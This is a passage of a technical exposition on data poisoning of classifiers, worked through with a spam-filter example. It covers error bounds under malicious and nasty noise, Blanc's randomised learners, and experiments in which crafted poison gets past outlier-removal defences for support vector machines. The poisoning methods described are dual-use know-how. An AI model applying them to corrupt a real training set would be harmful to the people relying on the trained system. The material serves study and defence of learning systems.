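In the realisable case h* has no clean error, so these are limits on the clean error itself. They reach one half, the error of a coin toss, when the adversary can replace 25 percent of the data, or when added poison makes up one third of it. At that point the guarantee no longer rules out a filter that does no better than chance.

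Both thresholds correspond to simple attacks on the filter that counts suspicious words. An adversary who can relabel messages chooses counts that cover half of the mail and relabels slightly more than half of the messages there, which is just over a quarter of the data. An adversary who can only add messages has to add slightly more poisoned messages at those counts than there are clean ones. The poisoned messages then number just over half of all the clean messages and make up just over a third of the combined set.

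In the agnostic case, less poisoning can raise the error to one half. If the best filter already has a clean error of 30 percent, an excess of 20 points is enough. The limits allow this once 10 percent of the data is replaced or 16.7 percent is added.

### Adding the sampling error

With a finite sample, the learner minimises the training error instead of err_Q. Each training error is within α of the error under Q, so

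err_Q(ĥ) ≤ train(ĥ) + α ≤ train(h*) + α ≤ err_Q(h*) + 2α.

Using this in the two proofs gives the finite-sample limits:

- 2δ + 2α if the adversary can replace examples,
- (ε + 2α)/(1 − ε) if the adversary can only add them.

In the running example, α is a constant times one percentage point, so the sampling term may be larger than the poison term of 2 points. A hundred times as much mail would cut the sampling term to a tenth without changing the poison term. One of the two α's is also larger than necessary, because h* does not depend on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of h* on a million messages is within about 0.16 points of its error under Q with probability 99 percent.

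The same argument covers an adversary who sees the sample before corrupting it. Each classifier's training error is then within ε + α of its clean error, where α is the sampling error before the attack, so the excess error is at most 2ε + 2α. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced this model, called nasty noise, in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, credits them with proving that empirical risk minimisation has a clean error of about 2ε under nasty noise in the realisable case. If the adversary instead adds poison after seeing the clean sample, the excess error is at most ε/(1 − ε) + 2α, with α calculated from the number of clean examples.

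The sample size needed rises steeply as the target error approaches the limit. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) studies this under malicious noise. To reach a clean error of τ, the poisoned fraction must be below τ/(1 + τ), which is the limit ε/(1 − ε) solved for ε. If the actual fraction is Δ below this maximum, empirical risk minimisation needs about dτ/Δ² examples.

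With d = 100 and 1 percent poison, that is about 22,000 examples for a clean error of 2 percent, but 1.4 million for 1.1 percent, ignoring constants. For two simple classes, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found efficient learners that need only about τ/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly 130,000 for a clean error of 1.1 percent.

### Accuracy and predictions

Poisoning can change a filter's behavior greatly while reducing its accuracy only slightly. Suppose that 30 percent of clean mail consists of newsletters and 31 percent of receipts, all of them legitimate, and that the provider's class contains only two filters. Filter g blocks all newsletters and filter h blocks all receipts, and both classify everything else correctly. The filters err on disjoint sets of messages, with clean errors of 0.30 for g and 0.31 for h, so the provider chooses g on clean data.

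Now an adversary adds 1 percent of poison, all of it newsletters. The measured errors become

- 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.3070 for g,
- 0.99 × 0.31 = 0.3069 for h.

With unlimited data, the learner switches to h. Clean accuracy falls by one point, from 70 to 69 percent, which is just within the limit of 1.01 points. But the filter now blocks receipts instead of newsletters, so its decision changes for 61 percent of all mail.

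The poisoned newsletters look like any others, and the adversary can label them correctly as legitimate. In the realisable case, added poison with correct labels was harmless. Here every available filter makes mistakes, so the adversary can do harm just by sending more of the mail that g misjudges.

The margin of 0.0001 in this example is too small for a million training messages to reveal reliably. Because of sampling error, the learner would pick g or h with nearly equal probability, whereas on clean data it would almost certainly pick g. With 1.2 percent poison, it would pick h more than 99 percent of the time.

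How many predictions can change depends on the clean error of the best filter. Wherever ĥ and h* give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The share of clean mail on which they disagree is therefore at most

err_P(ĥ) + err_P(h*) ≤ 2 err_P(h*) + excess error.

For h* = g, this bound is 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61, and the example reaches it because the two filters never misclassify the same message.

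In the realisable case err_P(h*) is zero, so the share of changed predictions equals the clean error of ĥ. The filter's behaviour therefore cannot change much if its accuracy changes only slightly. With 1 percent poison, the share of changed predictions is at most 2 percent if the adversary can replace mail and at most about 1.0 percent if the adversary can only add it. If the best filter instead has a clean error of 2 percent, adding 1 percent poison can change at most about 5 percent of predictions.

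### What breaks without each premise

The bound assumes that the test mail comes from P. If the mail has changed since the provider collected its clean data, and now follows a distribution P′ at distance δ′ from P, then Q is within δ + δ′ of P′ by the triangle inequality. The filter's error on the new mail then exceeds that of the best filter for that mail by at most 2(δ + δ′). If an adversary chooses the messages to be classified, an average over P no longer describes the filter's performance.

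A common mistake is to test on data held out from the poisoned training set. The test mail then comes from Q, and under Q, ĥ is within 2α of the best filter in the class, with no added term for the poison. Blanc points out that the literature on agnostic noise uses two definitions of error, one against the original labels and one against the corrupted labels. Against the corrupted labels, empirical risk minimisation achieves the best possible error of about ε in the realisable case. Against the original labels, its error can be twice as large. In the example with newsletters and receipts, h would have a slightly lower error than g on the held-out data, so the test would confirm the wrong choice.

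**The distance is at most δ.** If the provider underestimates the distance, the limit rises by two points for every additional point of poison. The larger danger is that training may weight examples unequally, because the distance must then be measured on the weighted data. For example, if 20,000 of 990,000 clean messages are spam and an adversary adds 10,000 messages marked as spam, poison makes up 1 percent of the data. If the provider then rebalances the labels so that spam has half of the total weight, the poison has a third of that half, or almost 17 percent of the total.

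**The bound assumes that the learner minimises the number of training errors.** The dictionary attack on SpamBayes shows how much accuracy a learner can lose when this premise fails. The same 1 percent of added poison could lower the accuracy of empirical risk minimisation by only about one point, plus sampling error. Training on a smooth surrogate for the error count can also fail. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that minimising a margin loss on sufficiently contaminated data misses a classifier with zero loss on clean data.

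Blanc and colleagues note that a brute-force search through the class for the classifier with the fewest training errors achieves an error of order ε for every learnable class, but usually takes too long. Whether a faster method exists depends on the class. For the filter that assigns a label to each count of suspicious words, a majority vote at each count is enough. For filters that block a message only if it contains every word on some list, Diochnos proves that finding the list with the fewest training errors is NP-hard. Other methods can still find a good list without minimising training errors, at least when the labels are clean or wrong only at random.

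If the learner's training error is within γ of the lowest in the class, the limit for replacement rises only to 2δ + 2α + γ. Kearns and Li prove a version that the provider can check by counting training errors. If some filter in a finite class is perfect and the rate of malicious noise is below τ/4, then with high probability, any filter that misclassifies at most a fraction τ/2 of the spam and at most τ/2 of the legitimate mail in the training set has a clean error below τ on each. With 1 percent poison and τ = 5 percent, the provider can stop searching once it finds a filter with a training error of at most 2.5 percent on each kind. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰ filters and 99 percent confidence, their proof requires about 36,000 training messages of each kind.

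**The class is fixed and the sample is large enough for it.** If the class contains all possible filters, the memorising filter described earlier counts as a minimiser, although it fails even without poison. The proof fails because low training error no longer implies low error under Q, so α is too large for the limit to exclude anything. A milder problem arises when the provider looks at the data before deciding which features to use. The class then includes every filter the provider might have ended up with, and α has to cover all of them.

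Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so Siry and colleagues doubt that classical measures of a class's size can give realistic bounds for them. The poison terms 2δ and ε/(1 − ε) do not depend on the size of the class, but the VC dimension gives no useful value for the accompanying sampling term for such networks.

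## The smallest error any learner can guarantee

Empirical risk minimisation limits the excess error to 2ε if the adversary can replace training data, and to ε/(1 − ε) if the adversary can only add poisoned data. No learner can guarantee a smaller excess error in either case if its classifier always gives the same message the same label, but smaller limits are possible in both cases if the classifier can choose labels partly at random.

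These results assume the realisable case, where the target is a rule in the class that makes no errors on clean mail. They leave out sampling error unless stated otherwise.

### Two targets, one dataset

Kearns and Li proved the limit for malicious noise by constructing two situations with different targets but identical training data. In a simplified version of their argument, two possible targets agree on every message except one offer, which makes up a share τ of clean mail. The offer is spam under one target and legitimate under the other.

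Under malicious noise, each training example is clean with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the adversary chooses it. Suppose the adversary always submits the offer with the wrong label. The offer then appears in the training data

- with the right label with probability (1 − ε)τ,
- with the wrong label with probability ε.

These are equal when τ = ε/(1 − ε). Then, whichever target is true, half of the copies are labelled "spam" and half "legitimate", and the rest of the data is the same too, so more data can't help the learner. Its classifier must either block the offer or let it through, and either choice misclassifies a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of clean mail under one of the two targets.

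Under nasty noise, where the adversary picks which examples to replace, the offer can make up 2ε of clean mail. The adversary changes the label on half of its copies, which is a fraction ε of the data. Again both targets produce the same data, so any fixed label the learner gives the offer is wrong on 2ε of clean mail for one of the targets. Blanc credits this argument to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. Because the adversary changes only labels, the limit of 2ε also holds for label-only noise. Knowing the distribution of messages doesn't help the learner, because it is the same for both targets.

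Empirical risk minimisation attains both limits, so it is optimal among learners that output ordinary classifiers. This result requires only that the class contain two filters that disagree on one message and agree on another, as nearly every useful class does.

The same method shows why training on only one kind of mail is risky. Suppose a provider learns only from messages that users report as spam, and doesn't know which of 11 templates are spam. Ten of them are, and each makes up 1 percent of all spam. The eleventh accounts for all legitimate mail. An adversary who controls just under 1 percent of the reports can use them to report the eleventh template, so that all 11 appear equally often. If the filter passes all 11, it misses 10 percent of spam. If it blocks any of them, it may block the legitimate one, and users would then lose all their legitimate mail. Kearns and Li show that, with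 t templates, a learner can guarantee an error below τ on each kind of mail with probability above 1 − 1/t only if the poisoned fraction is below τ/(t − 1). A sample of legitimate mail would show the provider which template to let through.

### Classifiers that flip coins

The limit ε/(1 − ε) does not hold for classifiers that flip coins, although Kearns and Li remark that their results also cover such classifiers. Suppose the filter blocks the offer with probability b. Its error is (1 − b)τ if the offer is spam and bτ if it is legitimate. The two errors add up to τ, so the larger is at least τ/2. Flipping a fair coin (b = ½) makes both errors τ/2, which is half the error the filter can guarantee without a coin.

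The filter has to flip a new coin for every copy of the offer. If the provider flips one coin during training and then treats all copies alike, the error still averages τ/2 but is the full τ half the time.

The example also shows that even a randomised classifier can't guarantee an error below ½ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise, or below ε under nasty noise. For a long time nobody knew whether learners could reach these values. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reached ½ε/(1 − ε), but only with more training examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached six sevenths of ε/(1 − ε). Blanc settled the question in April 2026. The table gives the smallest error a learner can guarantee for every class, with values for ε = 5 percent in brackets.

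| Noise | Ordinary classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | ε/(1 − ε) (5.3%) | ½ε/(1 − ε) (2.6%) |
| Nasty, message distribution unknown | 2ε (10%) | 1.5ε (7.5%) |
| Nasty, message distribution known | 2ε (10%) | ε (5%) |
| Labels only | 2ε (10%) | ε (5%) |

For malicious and nasty noise, Blanc's learners come within α of these values with about d/α² training examples, where d is the VC dimension. For label-only noise, about d/α⁴ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

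### What it costs not to know the distribution

An error of 1.5ε was unexpected because it lies between the earlier lower bound of ε and the 2ε of empirical risk minimisation. Blanc uses an attack that combines two kinds of deception to prove that no learner can guarantee an error below 1.5ε.

Suppose ε is 5 percent. Offers A and B each make up 5 percent of clean mail, and the other 90 percent is spread evenly over a very large number of rare messages. The class can label these messages in every possible way, so the label of one message reveals nothing about the others. The adversary replaces almost all copies of B with mislabeled copies of A. The few remaining copies of B are also mislabeled, and B is now as rare as each of the rare messages.

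The learner sees that A has contradictory labels and can do no better than flip a coin for it, which costs 2.5 points. It can't tell B from the other rare messages. If it distrusts the labels of rare messages, it makes mistakes on the 90 percent of mail whose labels are correct, so it does best to trust them all. It is then wrong about B, which costs another 5 points, for a total of 7.5. (With a finite VC dimension d, the limit is lower by a term of order 1/d. If ε is above one third, flipping a coin for every message is optimal.)

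A learner given the clean distribution can detect that B, which should make up 5 percent of the data, is nearly absent. It can then flip a coin for B as well as for A, which lowers its error to half of 10 percent, or 5 percent.

### One condition for every possible target

Blanc's learner for malicious noise doesn't try to work out which examples are poisoned. Instead, it looks for a randomised classifier h that would be accurate enough whichever filter in the class was the target. For every filter c in the class, h must satisfy this condition:

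*the share of training examples that c gets right and h gets wrong is at most half the share that c gets wrong.*

If c is the true target, this gives the optimal error. The target classifies every clean example correctly, so it makes mistakes only on poisoned examples, and these mistakes make up at most a share ε of the data. The mistakes of h on clean examples therefore make up at most ε/2 of the data. Clean examples make up 1 − ε of the data, so the error of h on them is at most ½ε/(1 − ε).

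To write the condition as a loss, let labels be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let h̄(x) be the average label that h gives to message x. The loss of h against c is the average over the training data of

c(x)y(2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y,

and the condition is that this average is at most zero. For an example that c gets right, the expression is four times the probability that h gets it wrong. For an example that c gets wrong, it is −2.

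The goal is to show that a single h can satisfy the condition for all filters at once. Because the loss is linear in h̄, von Neumann's minimax theorem makes it enough to show that, for any probability distribution over possible targets, some h satisfies the condition *on average*. This h may depend on the distribution.

Take one message, and let p be the probability that a target drawn from the distribution blocks it. Let b be the probability that h blocks it. If the training label is "spam", the condition on average is p(1 − b) ≤ ½(1 − p). If the label is "legitimate", it is (1 − p)b ≤ ½p. To satisfy both, h needs

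1 − (1 − p)/(2p) ≤ b ≤ p/(2(1 − p)).

Such a b always exists, because the lower end is at most the upper end when (2p − 1)² ≥ 0, which always holds. If 60 percent of the targets block the message, h should block it with a probability between 67 and 75 percent. If the targets are evenly split, b must be one half, so the factor in the condition cannot be smaller than one half.

### Why the learner uses votes

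A classifier that chooses b separately for each training message could fit the sample and still fail on new mail. Blanc avoids this by building h from a few filters in the class. The learner keeps a distribution over filters, draws seven for each message and takes their majority vote.

With p = 0.6, a majority vote of seven filters blocks the message with probability 0.71, which is in the required range. A single filter drawn at random blocks it with probability 0.6, which is too low. Near p = ½, b has to rise exactly twice as fast as p. It rises 1.875 times as fast with a vote of five filters and about 2.19 times as fast with a vote of seven. To get exactly two, Blanc uses the vote of seven with probability 16/19 and a single filter otherwise. The class of all votes of seven has a VC dimension of at most a constant times d, which keeps the sampling error small.

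To find the distribution, the learner repeats three steps:

1. Find the filter c for which the current h violates the condition most.
2. If the violation is below α, stop and output h.
3. Otherwise, give c some extra weight in the distribution and start again.

Step 1 finds c by empirical risk minimisation on weighted data. An example that h certainly gets right has weight 1, and one that it certainly gets wrong has weight 3. The search ends after a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

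**Label-only noise.** When the adversary changes only labels, Blanc uses a different condition. For each filter c, the share of training messages on which h disagrees with c must be no larger than the share of training labels that c gets wrong. The true target gets at most a share ε of the labels wrong, so h has an error of at most ε on these messages, which the adversary has not changed. The minimax step is also simpler here. Given any distribution over filters, h can give each message the label that most of them give it. Only the minority then disagrees with h, so its share is never larger than the share that disagrees with the training label. To keep the classifier simple, the learner replaces the full majority with a vote of about 1/α² filters.

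Blanc also shows that this condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a requirement from algorithmic fairness research. In that setting, the filters represent protected groups, and a predictor's average output for each group must be close to the group's average label.

**A known distribution of messages.** For nasty noise with a known distribution, the learner estimates, for each filter c, how much of the data the adversary would have had to replace if c were the target. It considers various sets A of messages and computes

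(share of training examples that c gets wrong or that lie in A) − P(A).

No example in clean data from target c has the wrong label, so the difference is close to zero. Replacing a fraction ε of the examples can raise it by at most ε. Apart from sampling error, the largest difference over all sets A is therefore evidence that at least that fraction of the examples was replaced. In the example with two offers, let A contain every message except B. A has a probability of 95 percent in clean data but contains nearly all of the training data, so the estimate is 5 percent even for a filter that agrees with the false label on B.

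The learner then looks for a classifier whose error against every c exceeds the estimate for c by at most α, and Blanc proves that one exists. (In the full method, a message can belong to A with a probability between 0 and 1.) The learner can use about d/α⁴ unlabelled messages instead of a complete description of P, as long as they come from P without tampering. A provider could therefore lower its guaranteed error from 7.5 to 5 percent by collecting trustworthy messages, without paying anyone to label them.

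### Why drawing one filter at random is not enough

A simpler learner would draw a single filter from the class at random for each message, with no voting. Blanc gives an example in which this learner can't reach the optimal error. Suppose there are 20 equally common templates, one of which is spam, and each filter in the class blocks exactly one template. An adversary relabels the spam template as legitimate, which changes 5 percent of the labels. The learner then sees 20 templates, all marked legitimate, and can't tell which one is spam.

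Any way of choosing a filter at random gives at least one filter a probability of 1/20 or less. If that filter is the target, the learner uses a wrong one at least 95 percent of the time. A wrong filter lets the spam template through and blocks a legitimate one, which is an error of 10 percent, so the average error is at least 9.5 percent. A filter that lets everything through has an error of 5 percent. The class doesn't contain this filter, but a vote of any three different filters produces it, because no template gets more than one vote to block it. A similar example shows that mixtures can't reach the optimum for malicious noise either.

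### Why no single learner is optimal for every kind of noise

Empirical risk minimisation is the best deterministic learner for malicious, nasty and label-only noise. No randomised learner that knows neither the type nor the amount of noise is optimal for both malicious and label-only noise. In one version of Blanc's example, an offer makes up 15 percent of the training data, with 10 percent of the data being copies marked as spam and 5 percent copies marked as legitimate. The rest of the data is plainly legitimate.

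- *Malicious noise at 5 percent.* The offer may really be spam, with all the "legitimate" copies added by the adversary. It then makes up 10.5 percent of clean mail, and the optimal guarantee allows an error of 2.6 percent. The filter must block the offer at least three quarters of the time.
- *Label-only noise at 10 percent.* The offer may really be legitimate, with two thirds of its labels changed. It then makes up 15 percent of clean mail, and the optimal guarantee allows an error of 10 percent. The filter must block the offer at most two thirds of the time.

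The data are the same in both cases, so no filter can satisfy both requirements. A provider that doesn't know what kind of attack to expect can still use the learner for malicious noise. That learner guarantees an error of 1.5ε for the other two kinds, so it beats every deterministic learner on all three.

### When coins are unnecessary

All the lower limits for ordinary classifiers rely on a heavy input, a single message that makes up a large share of the mail. Without heavy inputs, an ordinary classifier can do almost as well as a randomised one. The provider flips a coin in advance for each possible message and uses that result every time the message appears. Some results will be unlucky, but the errors average out over many messages.

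Suppose no message has a probability above p_max. Blanc shows that, with probability 1 − β, fixing the coins raises the error by at most a constant times

√(p_max · ln(1/β)).

If no message makes up more than a millionth of the mail, this is about 0.2 percentage points times the constant, at 99 percent confidence. The provider doesn't have to store a coin for every possible message, since it can compute each coin from the message and a short random key.

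Bulk mail contains heavy inputs, because a single campaign can send the same text to millions of people. Blanc suggests that a learner can memorise the labels of such messages. Memorising doesn't determine the correct label when poison has made the labels contradictory, but an employee can read a message that makes up several percent of all mail and label it by hand.

### Is nasty noise harder than malicious noise?

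As explained earlier, Blanc and colleagues can convert an efficient learner for malicious noise into one for nasty noise if it works on every clean distribution. A clean error of τ under malicious noise at rate ε then becomes about

(1 − ε)τ + ε

under nasty noise at the same rate.

Substituting Blanc's optimal error for malicious noise, τ = ½ε/(1 − ε), into the conversion gives ½ε + ε = 1.5ε, which is the optimal error for nasty noise. With ε = 5 percent, this is 0.95 × 2.63 + 5 = 7.5 percent. The deterministic optimum, τ = ε/(1 − ε), gives 2ε, or 10 percent. Blanc and colleagues had asked whether randomised classifiers allow a better conversion. The lower limit of 1.5ε shows that they don't. The same calculation also applies directly to Blanc's learner, without the conversion. Its mistakes on surviving clean examples make up at most ε/2 of the data, and the deleted examples add at most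 ε.

One difficulty in the conversion was making the learner succeed with high probability. With clean data, a provider can train several filters on separate parts of the data and keep the one that does best on another part. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail under nasty noise, because an adversary who sees the whole dataset can corrupt the parts in a coordinated way. Their alternative method needs an amount of data that grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the allowed probability of failure.

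If the learner needs to work for only one known distribution, the best possible error under nasty noise falls to ε, but efficient learners can still face the arbitrarily large gap described earlier. A learner with unlimited computing time can use its knowledge of the distribution to help detect deletions. An efficient learner designed for one distribution may have no good way to continue once the adversary has deleted something it depends on.

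### What efficient algorithms can achieve

Nearly all of these guarantees require finding the filter with the fewest errors on some dataset. Empirical risk minimisation does this once. Blanc's learner for malicious noise, which also gives 1.5ε for nasty noise, does it about 1/α times, and the learner for label-only noise does it about 1/α² times. Randomisation therefore doesn't add much running time when this step is fast.

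Blanc's learner for nasty noise with a known distribution instead relied on a brute-force search that nobody knew how to replace with such steps. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) showed how to replace it, using a learner that works in rounds. In each round, the learner forms a majority vote from its current distribution over filters, then uses error minimisation to find a possible target that the votes so far have matched poorly, and gives that target more weight. For each message, the final classifier picks a round at random and uses that round's vote. Its error is at most ε + α, and the number of training examples is of order d/α⁴, up to a logarithmic factor.

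The error-minimising step is easy for filters that only count suspicious words. Kearns and Li give an efficient algorithm for these filters that tolerates as much malicious noise as is possible among ordinary classifiers. For linear classifiers, which block a message when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold, the step is NP-hard in the worst case. Kearns and Li also consider filters that require every word on a list. They show that getting close to the optimal tolerance with an efficient algorithm that outputs such a list is at least as hard as improving on the best approximation then known for set cover, a standard optimisation problem.

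A learner can avoid the hard step if there is very little poison. If an efficient algorithm learns a class from m clean examples, Kearns and Li's method converts it into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (ln m)/m. For m = 1,000, this is about 0.7 percent times a constant. The conversion of Blanc and colleagues gives a similar result for nasty noise.

With more poison, the known efficient methods need assumptions about the distribution of messages. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, reach an error of 2ε + α under nasty noise when two conditions hold. A low-degree polynomial in the features must approximate the target, and low-degree polynomials must rarely take values far above their typical size on clean data. Normal distributions satisfy the second condition, as do independent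 yes-or-no features.

Their algorithm has two stages:

1. *Filtering.* Search for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the training data is much larger than it should be for clean data. Remove the examples on which it is largest, and repeat until no such polynomial is left.
2. *Fitting.* Find the low-degree polynomial that is closest to the remaining labels on average, and turn it into a classifier.

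Without filtering, a single poisoned example with extreme features could ruin the fit, because a polynomial can take arbitrarily large values. The filter uses a threshold that removes few clean examples. Some poisoned examples survive, but the good polynomial has only moderate values on them, which limits the damage they can do.

The same filtering also works when added poison outnumbers clean mail, provided that the target's errors on the whole dataset are few compared with the number of clean examples. For example, if an adversary adds two million messages to a million clean ones and the target gets only 20,000 of the three million wrong, the clean error is at most 2 percent plus α. Handling this much poison needs a stronger kind of polynomial approximation and can take much longer. For monotone functions, in which adding a feature can never turn a "block" into a "pass", the number of examples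 required grows exponentially with the number of features.

An error below 2ε is impossible only for ordinary classifiers, although the 2025 paper describes it as impossible in general. The 2026 paper reaches an error of ε + α with a randomised classifier, under the same assumptions about polynomials and clean data, by filtering the data again in every round. Before that paper, no efficient algorithm had achieved an error below 2ε, even for a linear classifier on normally distributed features.

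An algorithm is "efficient" here if its running time is polynomial in the number of features D when α is fixed. For a linear classifier, the running time is about D raised to the power 1/α², up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For α = 0.1 the exponent is of order 100, which makes the algorithm too slow to run on real mail. The words in real messages are also not independent, and the learner needs a trusted sample of unlabelled messages. Some assumption about the distribution is probably unavoidable, because there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn even linear classifiers from noisy labels on every distribution.

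## Learners that do not minimise the count of errors

The limits 2δ and ε/(1 − ε) hold when the provider's learner picks the filter with the fewest training errors. Few practical learners do this. Support vector machines and neural networks minimise a surrogate loss, a convex or smooth stand-in for the error count. Such learners can lose far more accuracy than the limits allow. The guarantees for these learners mostly depend on the number of examples the adversary controls, not on their share of the data.

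### Why a surrogate loss favours extreme examples

A linear filter gives each message a score s, which is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, and blocks the message if s is positive. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The hinge loss, which a support vector machine minimises, is max(0, 1 − ys), and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). An error adds 1 to the error count however wrong the score is, but both losses are unbounded test functions that keep growing as the score gets worse, so a small δ does not limit how far their averages can move.

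Suppose a filter has a single feature x and blocks a message when wx is positive. Clean spam has x = 1 and clean legitimate mail has x = −1, so every positive weight w gives a perfect filter. An adversary adds k messages with x = M, marked as legitimate, to n clean messages. The total hinge loss is

n · max(0, 1 − w) + k · max(0, 1 + Mw).

As w rises from −1/M to 1, the first term falls at rate n and the second rises at rate kM. If kM is larger than n, the total is smallest at w = −1/M, and the filter blocks all legitimate mail and lets all spam through. With 10,000 poisoned messages and 990,000 clean ones, any M above 99 is enough. A single poisoned message is enough if its M is above n. Minimising the logistic loss also gives a negative weight when kM is larger than n. A learner that minimises the count of errors would keep a positive weight, because a positive weight makes 10,000 mistakes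 and a negative one makes 990,000.

The damage is limited if the provider rejects extreme messages. Let L_P(h) and L_N(h) be the average hinge losses of a filter h on clean mail and on poison, let B be the largest hinge loss that h has on any message the provider accepts, and let r = ε/(1 − ε) be the number of poisoned messages per clean one. If ĥ minimises the hinge loss on the corrupted data, then for every h in the class

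err_P(ĥ) ≤ L_P(ĥ) ≤ L_P(ĥ) + r L_N(ĥ) ≤ L_P(h) + r L_N(h) ≤ L_P(h) + rB.

The first inequality holds because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every error, the second because losses are never negative, and the third because ĥ is the minimiser. Suya, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this form in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023). The poison term is B times as large as the one for error counting. In the example, if h is the filter with w = 1 and the provider accepts only messages with x between −9 and 9, then B is 10, and 1 percent poison can raise the clean error to at most 10.1 percent. If the provider accepts x = 100, the bound exceeds 100 percent.

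### Experiments on support vector machines

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), tested how much harm poison can do when a defender removes outliers before training a support vector machine. The defender computes the average feature vector of each class, called its centre, and discards examples that are far from the centre of their own class. Distance is measured either overall or only along the line between the two centres. The adversary knows the clean data and the training method, and can only add examples.

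A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed three attacks to get past five kinds of outlier detector, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on training loss. One of these attacks has two steps:

1. Find a decoy filter that has a high error on test data but a low loss on the clean training data.
2. Find poisoned examples that the detectors accept and that make the decoy the minimiser of the training loss.

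The attacks place the poisoned examples at a few points, so that each has close neighbours and looks normal. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class support vector machine with a fixed convex region of accepted examples for each class, poison at two distinct points can do as much damage as poison at any larger number of points.

Both papers count poison relative to the clean data. Three percent therefore means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones, or 2.9 percent of the training set. The ratio of poison to clean data is exactly ε/(1 − ε), so the error-count guarantee allows a rise of 3 points. (If poison made up 3 percent of the whole training set, it would allow 3.1.)

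| Data | Outlier filter | Poison per clean example | Error before | Error after | Rise allowed by the error-count limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews (2017) | True class centres | 3% | 12% | 23% | 3 points |
| IMDB reviews (2018) | Evaded by the attack | 3% | 12% | 29% | 3 points |
| Enron spam (2018) | Evaded by the attack | 3% | 3% | 24% | 3 points |
| Digits 1 and 7 (2017) | True class centres | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 30 points |
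| Digits 1 and 7 (2017) | Centres of the poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% | 30 points |
| Dogfish photographs (2017) | Centres of the poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% | 30 points |

The results for handwritten digits show how much the defence depends on trusted data. A defender who knew the true class centres kept the error at or below 4 percent against every attack in the 2017 experiments, and Steinhardt and colleagues computed an approximate upper limit of 7 percent for any attack. A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. The poison then moves a centre and tilts the line between the two centres, so the filter accepts examples well outside the region it would otherwise allow. The digit classifier was still safe with at most 5 percent poison.

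The text results do not show how much of the damage comes from the surrogate loss. A linear filter with D features has VC dimension D + 1. The IMDB training set had 25,000 reviews and 89,527 distinct words, and the Enron set in the 2017 paper had 4,137 emails and 5,166 words. With fewer examples than features, the sampling term in the error-count guarantee is too large for the guarantee to be informative, so an exact search for the fewest errors might also have failed. The guarantee's 3-point figure assumes unlimited data.

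Koh and colleagues also found that some common remedies don't work. Throwing out examples with a high loss fails because the adversary can choose poison that the poisoned filter fits well. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights and is meant to reduce the influence of any single example, can make the attack easier. This is because the learner is then less able to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its other decisions.

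### Why some datasets resist

Suya and colleagues ran the best known attacks on undefended support vector machines, with 3 percent poison. The different attacks did similar damage to any one dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. To explain this, they measured three quantities along the direction in which the clean filter's score changes:

- the *separation* between the average scores of the two classes,
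- the *spread* of scores within each class (the standard deviation),
- the *permitted range*, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that a poisoned example can have.

| Dataset | Error before | Rise | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
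| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The initial error does not predict the damage. Adult has the highest error before the attack and one of the smallest rises, while removing borderline emails from Enron cuts the initial error to 0.2 percent but leaves the filter just as vulnerable. (For all datasets, Suya and colleagues calculated the two ratios from test examples that the clean filter classified correctly.)

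The theory behind the three quantities comes from a simple case with one feature, in which each class follows a normal distribution and the weight can only be +1 or −1. Suya and colleagues prove that the best attack needs only two kinds of poison, one at each end of the permitted range and both with the wrong label. If the range is wide enough, the attack reverses the sign of the weight, as in the example with x = M, which turns a clean error of e into 1 − e. Otherwise it can only shift the threshold, which does little harm if the classes are far apart, because few clean messages score near it.

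For real datasets the evidence is a correlation, as Suya and colleagues point out. Their smaller experiments are consistent with it. Removing outliers from the Enron data raised the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11 and lowered the error after the attack from 34.8 to 28.8 percent. When they trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from neural networks of varying quality, better features increased both ratios and reduced the damage. Good features can therefore give a provider some protection, as long as nobody has poisoned the data used to learn them.

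Another way to limit the influence of extreme examples is to restrict how far each one can move the classifier during training. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study training shared across many computers. Each computer sends a gradient, the direction in which its own data would move the model, and a server averages only the gradients that agree best with each other. If the loss is convex with a bounded slope, and a share ε of the computers hold poisoned data, the poison adds a term of order ε/(1 − ε) to the bound on the gap between the loss on honest training data and the loss on new clean data.

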